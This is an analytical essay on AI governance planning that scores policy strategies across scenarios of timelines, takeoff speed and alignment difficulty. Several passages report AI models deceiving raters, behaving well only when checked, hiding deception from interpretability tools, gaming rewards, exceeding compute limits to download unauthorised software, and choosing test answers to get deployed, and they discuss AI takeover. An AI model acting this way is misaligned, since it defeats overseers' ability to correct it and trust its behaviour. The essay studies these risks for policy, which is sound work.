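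*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* defines takeoff speed as roughly the time either from AI that can't significantly automate the economy to full automation, or from subhuman AI to superintelligence. A superintelligent system could exist in a laboratory for years before most hospitals and factories had automated anything, so takeoff could be slow by the first measure and fast by the second. A usable level would be "less than twelve months from a Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI", which a government could compare with the time it needs to pass an emergency law.

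Speed is also different from continuity. If a reliable index of AI capability doubled every month, it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year without a single jump. If it stayed flat for five years and then rose tenfold overnight, progress would be far slower on average but much less continuous. In the smooth case, regulators could learn from the failures of intermediate systems but would have little time to act on the lessons. In the case with a jump, they would have years to prepare but no weaker version of the dangerous system to study. Staged safety tests therefore suit the smooth case better, provided the stages are short, while the case with a jump calls for rules that are already in force when it happens.

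### Polarity depends on what a lead can do

A lead is decisive when it lets the leader stop every rival from building comparable AI for as long as the leader chooses. A company whose model is three months ahead has the most powerful AI, but the world isn't unipolar if the company's rivals can still do as they like.

How long a lead must be to be decisive depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead when takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts six months, the leader finishes before its nearest rival has started. If it lasts four years, the rival follows nine months behind and may have time to respond. The Centre for Future Generations' threshold of a one-year lead is easy to observe, but it is a good sign of a decisive lead only if takeoff lasts less than about a year.

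Theft can also end a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. A planner could therefore define "unipolar" as a lead longer than the expected takeoff, held by an actor that can keep its models secret. The definition should also specify whether it counts companies or states. If three American companies have similar systems, the world is multipolar by a count of companies, but it could be unipolar by a count of states if Washington can direct all three.

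### A ten-level scale for alignment difficulty

Planners can define alignment difficulty by the techniques that would be enough to align transformative AI. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) develops such a scale from an informal one by Chris Olah of Anthropic. Each level names the least sophisticated technique that would work, and the later techniques build on the earlier ones.

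| Level | What would be enough | Why simpler methods would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | They would not: models already follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Training on human ratings of the AI's behaviour | Crude instructions miss unusual cases |
| 3 | Adding ratings by another AI that simulate human feedback ("constitutional AI") | Human ratings are too few and too unclear |
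| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods for supervising work that unaided humans can't judge | Models learn to deceive their human raters |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve | People can't develop good enough oversight alone |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal processes | Models stay deceptive even after perfect feedback on their behaviour |
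| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that researchers can still contain | Models hide deception from the interpretability tools |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise | Problems appear too suddenly, or only after release, so experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | Nobody can align deep learning systems |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

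The scale is ordinal, so level 6 isn't three times as hard as level 2, and an average of several people's levels means little. The order is also Martin's own judgement. He places interpretability above scalable oversight because he thinks it can solve more problems, though he notes that it might turn out to be easier.

Two breaks in the scale make it useful for a grid. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer enough, because a model that understands its situation may have learned to satisfy its raters instead of pursuing the intended goal. Above level 7, Martin assumes a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes able to avoid attempts to align it. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up, accordingly groups levels 1–3 as easy, 4–7 as medium and 8–10 as hard. Because the hard group already assumes a jump in capability, crossing these groups with a continuity axis would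 produce a contradictory cell that combines smooth progress with hard alignment.

The difficulty level also depends on which system people need to align. Martin discusses two possible standards for a technique, working on AI of any intelligence or working just well enough on AI that then reduces the remaining danger, for example by doing safety research. Researchers who agree about every technique may still choose different levels if one is thinking of superintelligence and the other of an automated researcher. A grid should therefore specify the system, preferably the same one used for timelines.

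### Why the evidence doesn't settle the level

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes what people would see at different levels. In the easy group, failures are noticeable and ordinary fixes work. For example, one automated research system tried to get around limits on its computer use and download unauthorised software because its developers had given it an oversimplified objective, but it made no strategic attempt to hide this. At levels 4 and 5, a model behaves well only where people can check its work. At level 6, it also behaves well in traps designed to catch it, because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

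Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of easy alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a model passes a test 95% of the time if the true difficulty level is 2 and 90% if it is 6. Someone who thought the two levels equally likely should raise the probability of level 2 only from 50% to about 51% after a pass. Bad behaviour in a staged test is also hard to interpret. In 2024, Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else, and the model chose test answers that would get it deployed. This showed that such deception was possible, but the test omitted many of the simpler safeguards, so it was little evidence of whether they would have been enough.

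Alexander sees signs of both easy and hard alignment in current models. Many cheat on tasks or exploit flaws in how developers reward them, but they also seem surprisingly friendly and show little sign of plotting. Neither observation distinguishes level 2 from level 6, because cheating that people easily notice fits the easy group, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would also seem friendly.

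Alexander also cites research on "emergent misalignment", which suggests that training a model towards good or bad behaviour in some respects can shift its other values in the same direction. If good behaviour spreads like this, alignment may be easier than pessimists expect. But in the future he considers most likely, developers learn to detect deception by examining models' internal processes, and some models learn to hide it when developers train against those detectors. He expects detection to succeed despite this, which corresponds roughly to level 6 on Martin's scale, but admits that he may not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

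A forecast that developers will fail isn't enough to determine the level of alignment difficulty either. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, which they expect in 2027. Companies could fail to align it by then at level 8 because nobody has the necessary theory, or at level 4 because nobody has finished building the oversight.

Current models are also weaker than the systems in the grid. In 2023, Martin thought GPT-4 plausibly needed only level 2 or 3, but a slightly more capable successor might need level 5. Planners therefore have good reason to keep both the easy and the medium groups. They can learn almost nothing about levels 8 to 10 from today's models, because at those levels success with weaker systems would not carry over to stronger ones.

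### Some levels tend to occur together

Planners can't get a cell's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its row and column unless the axes are independent. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that long timelines usually go with slower takeoff, because reaching the threshold later means a more gradual rise from what AI can already do. This is reasonable, but the argument is about progress before the threshold. Research could stall for fifteen years until someone found a missing idea, and progress after that could be very fast.

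Evidence about one axis can also be evidence about another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's November findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. His reason is that more capable AI does more research, which produces still more capable AI, though it is uncertain whether this feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate without more computing power. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, METR's findings are weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and the combination of short timelines and slow takeoff deserves more probability.

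The *Analysis* also links hard alignment to an advantage for attackers. If alignment is hard, defenders struggle to build AI they can rely on, while unaligned AI adds to the threats they face. The *Analysis* expects short timelines to favour attackers too, since a whole society has to adopt better defences but one attacker needs only a working tool. The link with alignment is less certain, because human attackers also need AI that does what they want, so hard alignment may hinder them too. And if planners count unaligned AI as an attacker, part of the correlation is true by definition, and they risk counting the same danger on two axes.

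To see how much correlation matters, suppose short and long timelines are equally likely, and so are fast and slow takeoff. Suppose the matching pairs, short with fast and long with slow, together have 80% of the probability.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| **Long timelines** | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If the axes were independent, every cell would have a probability of 25%. A planner who assumed independence would get the row and column totals right but give the two mismatched cells two and a half times their correct weight. To avoid this, planners should ask for a conditional estimate, such as how likely a fast takeoff is if timelines are short. Here that estimate is 80%, and multiplying it by the 50% chance of short timelines gives the 40% in the first cell.

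The totals do limit the values in the cells. If short timelines have a probability of *p*, fast takeoff has *q*, and both together have *x*, the other cells must be *p* − *x*, *q* − *x* and 1 − *p* − *q* + *x*, and none can be negative. With *p* at 70% and *q* at 60%, *x* must be between 30% and 60%. An expert who estimates *x* at 20% has given inconsistent numbers, and the planner can ask which of the three is wrong.

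### When to keep an unlikely cell

Planners can delete a cell that contradicts itself, such as one where takeoff ends before it starts, but they should be slower to delete one that is merely unlikely. They can safely remove a cell with a 10% probability if doing so wouldn't change which goal they choose. Suppose goal A beats goal B by 1 point in each of the three cells that make up the other 90%, and B is better in the 10% cell. A has the better average as long as B's advantage in that cell is less than 9 points. The advantage could easily be larger if a catastrophe would happen in that cell and only B would prevent it.

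A cell is also worth keeping if preparing for it is cheap, or if one of the proposed policies could make it more likely. Short timelines with slow takeoff may meet the first condition. Governments would face very capable AI soon but have several years to respond, so spending a modest amount now on staff who could draft and test emergency rules might be valuable.

The probabilities may be wrong. A planner who had used the AI Futures Project's August model and deleted everything below 5% would have removed the speed-up that its forecasters inferred from METR's estimate less than three months later. Small probabilities also add up. In a 16-cell grid, six cells at 4% each total 24%. If the grid is too large to score, planners can merge each unlikely cell with the neighbour in which the goals would perform most similarly, and publish a list of the mergers so that critics can undo them.

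## Scoring policy goals in each cell

Once planners have defined the cells, they score how well each policy goal would do in each one, using a number, a colour or a word such as "promising". Two people can give the same score but mean different things by it. For example, one may mean that mandatory audits would make a catastrophe less likely if a government adopted them, while the other may mean that a campaign for audits is a good use of next year's money, which also depends on whether the campaign would succeed.

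Planners also need to say what they are comparing the goal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 90% to 92% if alignment is easy and from 40% to 60% if it is hard. Scoring the resulting chance gives audits 92 in the easy cell and 60 in the hard one, while scoring the increase gives them 2 and 20. Scoring the increase is better for choosing goals, because the resulting chance mostly reflects how safe the cell would be without audits.

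The results also depend on whether a planner scores a broad strategy or the individual measures within it, because a measure can be useful in cells where the strategy does badly. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, help a regulator enforce safety rules, but they also help states that want to halt development show each other why they should. A planner who scored only the regulatory strategy would miss the second use.

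### Three strategies in one grid

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, the December 2024 comparison whose timeline labels have since gone stale, scores three broad strategies:

- **Cooperative Development.** National and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead over careless ones. The trustworthy developers use it to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads.
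- **Strategic Advantage.** The United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to build aligned AI before anyone else.
- **Global Moratorium.** States jointly stop development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power, and resume once they have adequate safeguards.

The *Analysis* presents its results as a heat map, a grid coloured by preferred strategy. The table shows the pattern described in the paper's text.

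| | By 2027 | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment (levels 1–3)** | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| **Medium (4–7)** | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
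| **Hard (8–10)** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Cooperative Development is the best strategy in every cell of the right-hand column because it needs time more than anything else. Over twenty years, states can negotiate, societies can adopt defences, and researchers may find a safer kind of AI even if today's kind is impossible to align. The other two strategies do worse because they start too early. A race would speed up AI and worsen rivalries without securing an advantage any sooner, and a campaign for a moratorium would use up political support long before the critical period.

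With under five years left, the *Analysis* expects the temptation to race to be too strong for cooperation. If alignment is easy, the main danger is that powerful AI reaches malicious users before anyone has built defences, and a single government-run project could keep it from them. If alignment is of medium difficulty, such a project is also attractive because it can do as much safety research as it likes, whereas a regulator has to make many companies do it. But the project may be unable to tell an aligned system from one that is pretending, which is an argument for stopping development.

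When alignment is hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because every competitor would build something it can't control. The *Analysis* therefore favors a moratorium, but it is inconsistent about which timelines this applies to. Its summary includes all timelines up to twenty years, while a later passage refers to timelines under ten. The *Analysis* also argues that a moratorium may be necessary by 2027 even if alignment is easy, because a society with only a few years to adapt would face too much risk from misuse and war.

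The *Analysis* describes Strategic Advantage as more important when alignment is easier, but elsewhere as favoured when alignment gets harder. Both can be true if Strategic Advantage is being compared with different alternatives. As alignment gets harder, a government project becomes more attractive relative to Cooperative Development, which depends on many companies being careful, but less attractive relative to a moratorium. A map that shows only the highest-scoring goal in each cell leaves out these comparisons, along with the size of its lead, which planners will need when they combine scores across cells.

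Takeoff speed and polarity would change which goal scores best in some cells. Cooperative Development does best in a slow takeoff, which gives societies time to adopt defences. A fast takeoff suits Strategic Advantage, because a leader can pull away before its rivals respond. It also makes a moratorium more necessary but leaves states less time to negotiate one. One reader objected that Strategic Advantage is a good choice only for a country confident of winning the race. The objection is fair, because the two-axis map would give the same recommendation to a country two years behind as to one two years ahead.

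### What counts as a good outcome

The *Analysis* ranks outcomes by four aims, in this order:

1. Prevent extinction, and futures in which suffering permanently outweighs flourishing.
2. Prevent lasting outcomes that are much worse than they could be, such as an authoritarian surveillance state that nobody can remove.
3. Prevent any unnecessary permanent commitment to one set of values, even good ones.
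4. Keep moral and political progress possible in a world that is safe from existential catastrophe.

The list is meant to suit people with different moral views, and most of them would probably accept the order. They could still disagree about how much of a lower aim to sacrifice for a higher one. Suppose a government-run project has a 10% chance of ending in extinction and a 30% chance of ending in permanent authoritarian rule, while the chances for cooperation are 11% and 5%. Someone who applies the order strictly prefers the government project because its extinction risk is lower. Someone who considers permanent authoritarian rule half as bad as extinction prefers cooperation, because its total harm is 11 + 2.5 = 13.5, compared with 10 + 15 = 25 for the government project.

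The *Analysis* says its ranking should help readers trade off war, authoritarianism and AI takeover against each other, but the ranking can't do that without weights. A planner who uses these aims has to add weights, or at least score each aim separately so that readers can apply their own.

The list also omits the medicines and wealth that a moratorium would delay, although the *Analysis* counts this delay against a moratorium elsewhere. The omission makes little difference to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, but it matters a lot in the easy-alignment row, where a score based only on avoiding catastrophes would make delay look almost harmless.

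A score based only on *AI* catastrophes has the opposite fault in that row, because the problem would count as solved once AI does what its developers intend, even if they intend to take over a country. Planners can correct for this by scoring the state of the world some years after transformative AI arrives, including who holds power and whether anyone can remove them. But experts who agree about the technology may then disagree about the score for political reasons.

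### Two assumptions that carry the map

The *Analysis* assumes that governments could carry out each of the three strategies, even if some would be harder to enact than others. This means assuming that China might negotiate in good faith, that strong evidence of danger could persuade states to slow down, and that regulators could write safety rules that work. The assumption helps identify which strategy would be best if adopted, but a strategy can score best in a cell and still be a poor one to campaign for.

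The other assumption is that the reader is roughly indifferent between the strategies before considering timelines and alignment difficulty. The *Analysis* admits that this is unrealistic and says the assumption is meant to isolate the effect of the two variables. The map therefore shows which way each variable should push a reader, but it shows which strategy to choose only if the reader started out indifferent.

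Suppose that short timelines and medium alignment difficulty add 4 points to Strategic Advantage, 3 to a moratorium and none to Cooperative Development. A reader who starts all three goals at zero chooses Strategic Advantage. Another reader accepts the same scores for timelines and alignment but starts Strategic Advantage at -3, because a race could start a war. Strategic Advantage then totals 1 point, so this reader chooses the moratorium.

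The *Analysis* calls Cooperative Development the default because that goal has the fewest risks of its own, and says Strategic Advantage has the most. If the scores had included these judgements, Cooperative Development would probably have won more cells and Strategic Advantage fewer.

### Does a small chance of hard alignment favour a moratorium?

Another objection concerns readers who don't know which row they are in. One commenter argued that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, because losing control of AI would be far worse than delaying it. He made an exception for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of preventing good AI forever. A contributor to the *Analysis* replied, agreeing that its cells assume certainty about timelines and alignment, and that a moratorium would probably do better once readers allowed for uncertainty. But he added that a half-successful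 moratorium could be the worst result, because careful developers would lose their lead and with it the chance to build defences.

Both points can be tested with invented scores out of 100.

| | Easy alignment | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | 90 | 10 |
| Moratorium that holds | 80 | 60 |
| Moratorium that leaks | 75 | 5 |

A moratorium that is certain to hold loses 10 points when alignment is easy and gains 50 when it is hard, so its average score is better if the chance of hard alignment is above 10/60, or about 17%. The risk that the moratorium becomes permanent raises this threshold, as the commenter expected. If that risk lowers the moratorium's easy-alignment score from 80 to 70, the threshold is about 29%.

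A confident estimate below 17% would be difficult to defend. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Alignment could still be easy, but the lack of proof gives planners little reason to rule out the hard row.

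The result changes if the moratorium might leak.

| Chance that the moratorium holds | Chance of hard alignment above which it is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 10% | 97% |

If the chance that states can enforce the moratorium is below about 9%, the moratorium is worse even if alignment is certain to be hard. On these numbers, the commenter's claim holds for a moratorium that states can enforce but not for one they probably can't.

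This result depends on a leaky moratorium doing harm, and many failed campaigns would never produce one. If governments refuse to sign a treaty, the careful developers don't slow down, and they keep their lead. If such a failure leaves the world where Cooperative Development would have left it, the threshold stays at 17% however unlikely success is, apart from the money and effort spent on the campaign. The contributor's warning therefore applies mainly to moratoriums that bind only some countries or companies. A treaty that takes effect only after every leading AI state has joined and inspections are in place would avoid much of the danger.

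People disagree about how well a moratorium would hold. One reader of the *Analysis* thought that a ban on large training runs would delay dangerous AI by a year or two at best, because researchers would find ways to build it on personal computers. Another expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence built by a multi-billion-dollar project and one that runs on a few consumer chips. If the second reader is right, a moratorium would be much more useful, since inspectors can find a huge data centre more easily than a desktop computer.

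### The 2024 feasibility judgements, two years later

The *Analysis* ranked the strategies by how easily the AI governance community could persuade governments and companies to adopt them. Cooperative Development came first because governments were already setting up AI safety institutes, holding summits and requiring companies to report on their models. Strategic Advantage came second because of investment in American chip production and some interest in Congress, and the moratorium came last.

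Events in late 2026 mostly fit this order. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Cooperative Development relies on measures like these.

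Britain has proposed the international part. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It has four guardrails:

- People can control AI and step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
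- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four is a halt to development, so the proposal is much closer to Cooperative Development than to a moratorium.

But the accord is a weak version of the strategy. It carries no penalties for missed deadlines, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to the *Analysis*, voluntary commitments might be enough if developers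 were responsible and takeoff was slow, but in less favourable conditions Cooperative Development would probably need strict regulation and a deliberate effort to build defences.

The *Analysis* ranks Cooperative Development as easy to enact partly because governments have adopted mild measures, but only a demanding version of the strategy scores best in the harder cells. A planner who combines the feasibility of the mild version with the benefits of the demanding one will overrate the strategy, so each version needs its own row in the grid.

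American policy also mixes strategies that the *Analysis* scored separately. The government's AI Action Plan declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). But the accord leaves the leading systems with private companies, whereas Strategic Advantage would put them under government control. The heat map has no row for this combination, which could have the main drawback of Strategic Advantage, a more intense race, without the central control that was supposed to justify it.

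Timing is another difficulty, because the Compact can't be agreed before 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. The *Analysis* uses a different threshold, AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, which may be reached later. Still, a planner who accepts those forecasts should give substantial weight to the two left-hand columns, where Cooperative Development wins no cells. The strategy that governments find easiest to adopt could then be the least likely to work in time.

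### RAND's robust and timeline-contingent policies

Sarma and colleagues sort policies into two classes instead of scoring them in a grid. Robust policies are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. For governments, these mean building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only on a particular schedule, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI will arrive soon, or a wait-and-see approach to helping workers if it won't.

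The sorting is easy to use and gives officials something to do before forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues argue that a government caught unprepared could face severe harm, while one that prepared too early would still have useful staff and testing facilities. But they also note that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions this prevents. Building capacity first is a reasonable way to limit the risks of both preparing too late and regulating too early.

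However, the robust policies are all described in general terms, which makes it easy to imagine a version that suits each future. It is harder for specific versions, such as the invented ones below, to pass the test.

| General policy | A specific version | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | A training scheme whose first engineers start work in 2031 | AI arrives before 2029 |
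| Ability to evaluate AI | Tests of how finished models behave | Models behave well only when someone can check |
| Tracking capabilities | A register of very large training runs | Developers no longer need very large runs |
| International coordination | A forum for the United States and its allies | A rival state has equally powerful AI |

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations may not mature under the shortest credible timelines, in which human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029. By their account, some measures in the robust class therefore fail in at least one important column. They sensibly conclude that governments should begin at once and put the quickest measures first, but this makes the choice of measures depend on timelines.

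Flexibility is part of the explanation, along with generality. Experts on a government's staff can work on whatever problem turns up, whereas a rule about one kind of training run applies only to that kind. This flexibility is valuable in its own right, and Sarma and colleagues say it is why capacities last through changes of technology. But a capacity reduces risk only if someone uses it. A team that finds a dangerous flaw does little good if no official has the power to delay the system's release, so planners should score evaluation together with the power to act on the results.

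The standard for passing is also low. Almost any useful institution has some value in every future, so passing can't show that an institution deserves money more than the alternatives do. Suppose a testing centre would add 2 points in every cell, and an emergency law would add 10 in half the cells and nothing in the rest. Only the centre has value in every cell, but a government that can afford just one of them has good reason to consider the law.

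Sarma and colleagues also sort policies only by timelines, but a policy that is robust across timelines can still be harmful on another axis. They recommend steady support for domestic AI research, computing infrastructure and talent whatever the timeline, because such investments take years to produce results. If alignment is hard, though, support that speeds up the most capable systems could shorten the time left to solve it. Funding AI safety research would be safer in that row, so "AI research" is too broad a category to score.

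Planners can handle mixed cases by scoring the parts of a policy separately. Sarma and colleagues say governments can wait for observable effects, such as job losses, before expanding support for workers, but must build the means of delivering it years earlier. Preparing the benefit system is therefore useful across most timelines, while paying larger benefits makes sense only once jobs start to disappear.

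### Where the goals come from

All these exercises begin with a list of strategies or policies that somebody chose, so good goals missing from that list never get scored. Planners can reduce the risk of omissions by working backwards from several good outcomes. One might be an enforced treaty between the United States and China, whose preconditions include diplomats who know the subject and a way to monitor large data centres. Another might be a careful national project with a long lead, which would need strong security and outside checks on the people in charge. Preconditions that several outcomes share are natural goals to score first.

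They can also ask a large group. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great moral weight to humanity's long-term future. Of the 229 people it contacted, 107 (47%) responded. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, commissioned the survey, which listed 53 possible "intermediate goals", roughly the same as policy goals.

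A list of 53 goals is a valuable starting point, especially for a team that would otherwise score only the few goals it already favours. The ratings are harder to use. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each goal, so a low rating might mean that the goal is harmful, that it is hopeless, or that it already has enough money. The ratings also did not apply to particular futures. Rating every goal in each of nine cells would have required 53 × 9 = 477 judgements from every respondent.

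Rethink Priorities also asked respondents for their theory of victory and their estimate of existential risk from AI. A planner with access to the individual answers could compare how people with high and low risk estimates rated each goal. This would give only a rough idea of which goals depend on alignment being hard, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as their politics or how much they trust companies.

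The survey predates ChatGPT, and someone who worked on it has since warned that readers might notice odd omissions as a result. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, so outsiders will find it harder to check a grid based on them. The list of goals is therefore more useful now than the scores, but it needs new entries for options that have become politically possible since 2022.

### Rating desirability and probability separately

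Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, avoided one of these ambiguities by asking European experts both how desirable and how probable each of eight possible developments was. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards a consensus. They invited 203 people in spring 2024, and 29 responded over the two rounds, most of them academics, policymakers and think-tank staff.

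| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by 2030 | 86% called it desirable or very desirable | About a quarter called it likely or very likely |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever larger AI models within a few years | 48% called them desirable or very desirable | 46% called them unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI moving too fast for governments over the next ten years | 86% called it undesirable or very undesirable | 81% called it likely or very likely |

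Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a desirability-probability gap. If experts had given global governance a single rating, one who thought it excellent but unlikely and one who thought it mediocre but easy might both have given it a middling score, even though they would advise a government very differently.

The experts' probability ratings reflect whether they thought something would happen, but to assess a goal's feasibility, a planner needs to know how much a serious effort would raise the chance. A treaty that is unlikely because no government has tried could be a better target than one that is unlikely because every government opposes it. Multiplying the two ratings wouldn't help either, because a 2 on a five-point scale doesn't mean a 40% chance.

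Ojanen and colleagues also found that the form of the question affected the result. The experts rated new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance as highly desirable, but put citizen participation last when they had to rank priorities. People can rate every goal highly, so ratings don't force them to choose. Rankings do, but they don't show how strongly people prefer one goal to the next. The experts complained that many options deserved equal rank, and the second round omitted the ranking questions. Asking people to divide 100 points among the goals would force them to choose and show how strongly they preferred each one.

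In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes, which is close to asking what makes a policy robust. Of the experts who answered, 84% rated resources for enforcement as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology and only half for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. A planner who scores "an AI law" without specifying the enforcement budget may therefore omit its most important part.

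The panel was small and included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. It may also help explain why 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, the approach that the White House accord takes. Ojanen and colleagues think the finding about enforcement is less affected by this bias, since companies also want to know how regulators will apply the law.

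The Rethink Priorities respondents and the European panel were experts on much the same subject but had different concerns. Several of the Europeans said they worried more about near-term harm to society than about existential risk, and the panel's most common concern was the concentration of power in AI companies. A planner who drew scorers from only one group would get a grid that reflected that group's priorities in every cell. It is safer to recruit from both, ask each person to score a short list of goals in a few contrasting cells, and publish the scores by group before averaging them.

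## Weighting the cells by probability and by how much action can change

Scores show what a goal would achieve in each cell, but planners still have to decide how much each cell should count. A cell's weight is its probability times its leverage, which is how much a given effort can change the outcome if that scenario occurs. Probability alone is a poor guide because the most likely future may be one in which nobody can change much.

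Suppose a foundation thinks long timelines are 70% likely and short ones 30%, and it can prepare for only one. Its budget could lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if timelines are long, or by 2 points if they are short. Preparing for long timelines gives an expected reduction of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points, while preparing for short ones gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, so the foundation should prepare for short timelines even though they are less likely.

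Planners who have scored each goal by the improvement it would bring have already counted leverage, so they only need to multiply their scores by probability. Including a separate figure for leverage would count it twice. A separate figure is more useful earlier, when planners are deciding which cells to design goals for.

### Forethought's three scenarios

Many people who work on AI safety argue for concentrating on short timelines, even if long ones are more likely, because they expect more leverage there. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill (Forethought, January 2026), tests this argument by comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

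| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps through a newer company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| **Takeoff** | Fast, driven mainly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| **The world by then** | Much like today, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Nearly a decade of experience with AI at today's level or above | AI is part of most economic and social life |
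| **People working on AI safety** | Plenty of money, but little time to spend it well | More people, money and knowledge | Two more decades of growth, but perhaps a crowded field with few good opportunities |

Taylor and MacAskill separate two kinds of benefit. *Takeover impact* comes from making it less likely that AI systems seize control from people:

**takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover**

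*Trajectory impact* comes from improving the futures in which people keep control, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup:

**trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover**

Preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a permanent dictatorship follows, and a plan for sharing power fairly achieves nothing if AI takes over first. People who compare timelines often overlook this and consider only the first term in each formula, which is how much progress they could make on their own problem.

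The newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, puts both benefits into one expression. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript *b* for the baseline and *x* for the situation after the action. The gain is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

Value runs from 0, for a future after AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. If an action raises the probability of avoiding takeover (*P*) from 80% to 82% and the value of a future without takeover (*K*) from 0.20 to 0.21, the lower takeover risk adds 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 and the better future adds 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082. The increase in *K* looks smaller but adds about twice as much, because a future without takeover was initially worth only a fifth of the best achievable one.

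### Estimating the value of a future without takeover

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures, and that any one of four failures in the next century would make such a future very unlikely:

- **Extreme concentration of power:** fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.
- **Other catastrophes:** a war or an engineered pandemic, for example, causes extinction or lasting damage to civilisation.
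- **Poor starting values:** too few people with influence have values that would lead to good ones after careful reflection.
- **Failed reflection or bargaining:** people commit to their values too early, for example, or groups with different values can't make deals that benefit them all.

Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming the world had avoided AI takeover and the failures listed before it. They then multiplied the four chances.

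| Chance of avoiding | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Poor starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value as printed** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

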